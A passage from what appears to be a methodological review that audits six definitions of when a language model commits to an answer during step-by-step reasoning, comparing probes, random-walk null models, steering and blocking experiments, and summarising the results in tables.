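Zhang and colleagues avoid one source of circularity by defining commitment before they train any probe. They measure the log odds of two possible endings, such as "yes" and "no", and their version of the last-switch rule uses a margin of 2 (a probability of about 88%). They then train the probes to predict this quantity, so a powerful probe cannot create the commitment point.

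The tests used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on short tasks with a fixed layout. In most tasks, the model had to add two pairs of numbers, add the totals, state whether the result was even or odd, and then give a verdict. In another, it had to say which of two sums was larger. The rule returned "none" in 2 of 64 runs on the comparison task and in none of the 288 runs on the others.

The main result is that commitment came before the visible answer, by an average of 17 to 31 tokens. The lead has to be positive, because the definition considers only tokens before the answer appears. Only the share of runs that committed and the size of the lead could have turned out differently. In the basic task, the model's average lead was 17 tokens. The answer appeared after about 43 tokens, so an unbiased random walk would have an average lead of about half that, or 21 tokens, even without a decision,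 and somewhat less once the margin of 2 applies.

The layout may explain much of that lead. The two partial sums determine whether the grand total is even, but the model still had to write the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the start of the last line before giving its verdict. A model that worked out the answer from its own partial sums would therefore have a lead of several tokens. Zhang and colleagues accept that the size of the lead depends on the template. A stricter replication still found a lead, but a shorter one.

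Their threshold check provides better evidence. Raising the required margin from 2 to 8 increases the required odds from about 7:1 to about 3,000:1. If the preference grew slowly, commitment would come much later under the stricter rule.

| Task | Average lead, margin of 2 | Average lead, margin of 8 | Difference in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, basic layout | 17.4 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Even or odd, different wording | 19.7 | 15.3 | 4.4 |
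| Even or odd, different answer words | 17.2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Which sum is larger | 31.1 | 20.8 | 10.3 |

In the even-or-odd tasks, the preference went from moderate to overwhelming within about one to four tokens, which is too abrupt to come from adding up many small, equal steps. In the comparison task, the change was slower and began after only about five tokens, before the model could have written out both sums. The model may have started with a rough guess based on the numbers in the question and then become more confident in it. Committing to an answer did not guarantee that it was right in this task either, since the model committed to a wrong answer in eight runs.

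The commitment time can only be identified in retrospect, because the lead could change again until the answer appears. A live rule that stops as soon as the margin is large can stop too early. Zhang and colleagues report that calibrated live rules can predict the final answer on held-out runs, which is harder than finding the commitment time afterwards. This shows that the answer is predictable at that time, but a large lead in a tally would also make it predictable.

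Zhang and colleagues' interventions were too weak to test whether the answer was settled. Their strongest steering shifted the log odds by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, while the preferred answer led by about 2.58 on average. It changed the preferred answer in 1.6% of cases and never changed the answer the model then wrote. Steering at the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best predicted the preference had less effect than steering at randomly chosen heads. Steering this weak would probably have failed before commitment as well as after it, and they leave that comparison for future work.

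### Three other definitions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model's text reveals with what its activations reveal. As Scalena and colleagues describe the method, one system guesses the final answer from the reasoning up to some step, and a probe on the activations or a forced answer provides another guess at the same step. If the probe or the forced answer is more accurate than the guess from the text, Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative. They found that the answer was often decodable before it appeared in the text, and that the gap depended on the task's difficulty.

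This measure can give a negative result, because the gap may be zero. Comparing the model with a reader of the text is also useful because it removes whatever an outsider could infer from the words alone. But a weak reader would leave a gap even if the model had decided nothing. The measure also shows only when an answer becomes available, and that answer can still change. Halfway through the random walk, the current sign predicts the outcome with 75% accuracy, while someone who couldn't see the tally would do no better than chance. The gap would be 25 points, even though the outcome isn't decided until the end.

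Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead use the share of sampled continuations that reach each answer. Of the six definitions, theirs comes closest to measuring how open the outcome still is, because these shares estimate the probability of each final answer rather than what the model would say if interrupted. The random walk still commits on every trial under their rule.

Sampling also adds noise to the search. Suppose an answer's true probability is 70% and the researcher draws 20 continuations. The observed share will reach 80% about 24% of the time, so in a search over many points, some will pass or fail by luck. The researcher could use half of the continuations to locate the point and the other half to estimate how settled the answer is there.

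Under Dalton's rule, a run counts as uncommitted only if its last forced answer is wrong. The share of uncommitted runs is therefore the error rate at the last cut, and the label "uncommitted" makes the rule look more cautious than it is.

The same study gives more useful evidence on whether individual steps matter. Dalton blocked the model's access to parts of its reasoning on 51 addition problems and let it continue. Blocking the line that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random line. Blocking both that line and the one before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, did significantly more damage than blocking a random pair, at least in the fully trained version. Either line could supply the carry if the other was missing.

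Dalton cautions, based on this, that a statement can be dispensable on its own and still belong to a process the answer depends on. This caution applies to the commitment boundary. If a model states its result before the boundary and checks it afterwards, removing the check will usually change nothing, because most results are right. But the check might matter when the result is wrong. To find out, a researcher could introduce an error before the boundary, let the model continue, and count how often the later reasoning corrects it.

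Attempts to change the carries directly mostly failed. On 64 pairs of problems that differed in one carry, a method that learned which part of the activations to swap produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for the earliest version of the model and 12.5% for the fully trained one. Copying activations from one problem to the other at a single layer never produced it. The analyses cover only reasoning that ended naturally, and the fully trained version sometimes failed to stop, so they leave out some of the least settled runs.

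### Results of the audit

| Study and definition | Can it return "none"? | Null or placebo | Held-out test | Independent test | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues: largest rise in confidence | No | No simulated graded process; cuts at fixed percentages come closest to a placebo | Probes worked on new questions and other benchmarks | Corrupted numbers, with unequal conditions and no placebo boundary | Where reasoning changes the answer, gpt-oss-20b's forced answer to MATH-500 problems usually appears abruptly |
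| Okcu and colleagues: last change of preferred action | No | Sentences at matched positions, but not earlier switches | For the decoders, not for the commitment point | One inserted sentence reversed most strong preferences; steering did no better than a random vector | The preference firms up gradually, and new text can still reverse it |
| Zhang and colleagues: last change, with a margin of 2 in log odds | Yes, in 2 of 352 runs | A random walk gives leads of similar size in the even-or-odd tasks | Calibrated live rules predicted answers on held-out runs | Steering was too weak to give a verdict | In short tasks the preference stabilises before the verdict, abruptly in some of them |
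| Boppana and colleagues: probe or forced answer beats a reader of the text | Yes, if there is no gap | The reader of the text is a baseline; a random walk would also show a gap | Should use new questions, not new runs of old ones | Should check whether later text changes the answer | The answer can be available before the text mentions it |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues: one answer's share of continuations stays above a threshold | Yes | A random walk commits on every trial | Should locate and test with separate continuations | Should change the text after the claimed point | A direct estimate of how open the outcome still is |
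| Dalton: every later forced answer is correct | Yes, if the last one is wrong | Random lines and random pairs of lines, for the blocking test only | Interventions used separate problem pairs | Blocking a pair of carry lines did more damage than blocking a random pair; swapping carries mostly failed | Written steps can support the answer jointly even when each is dispensable |
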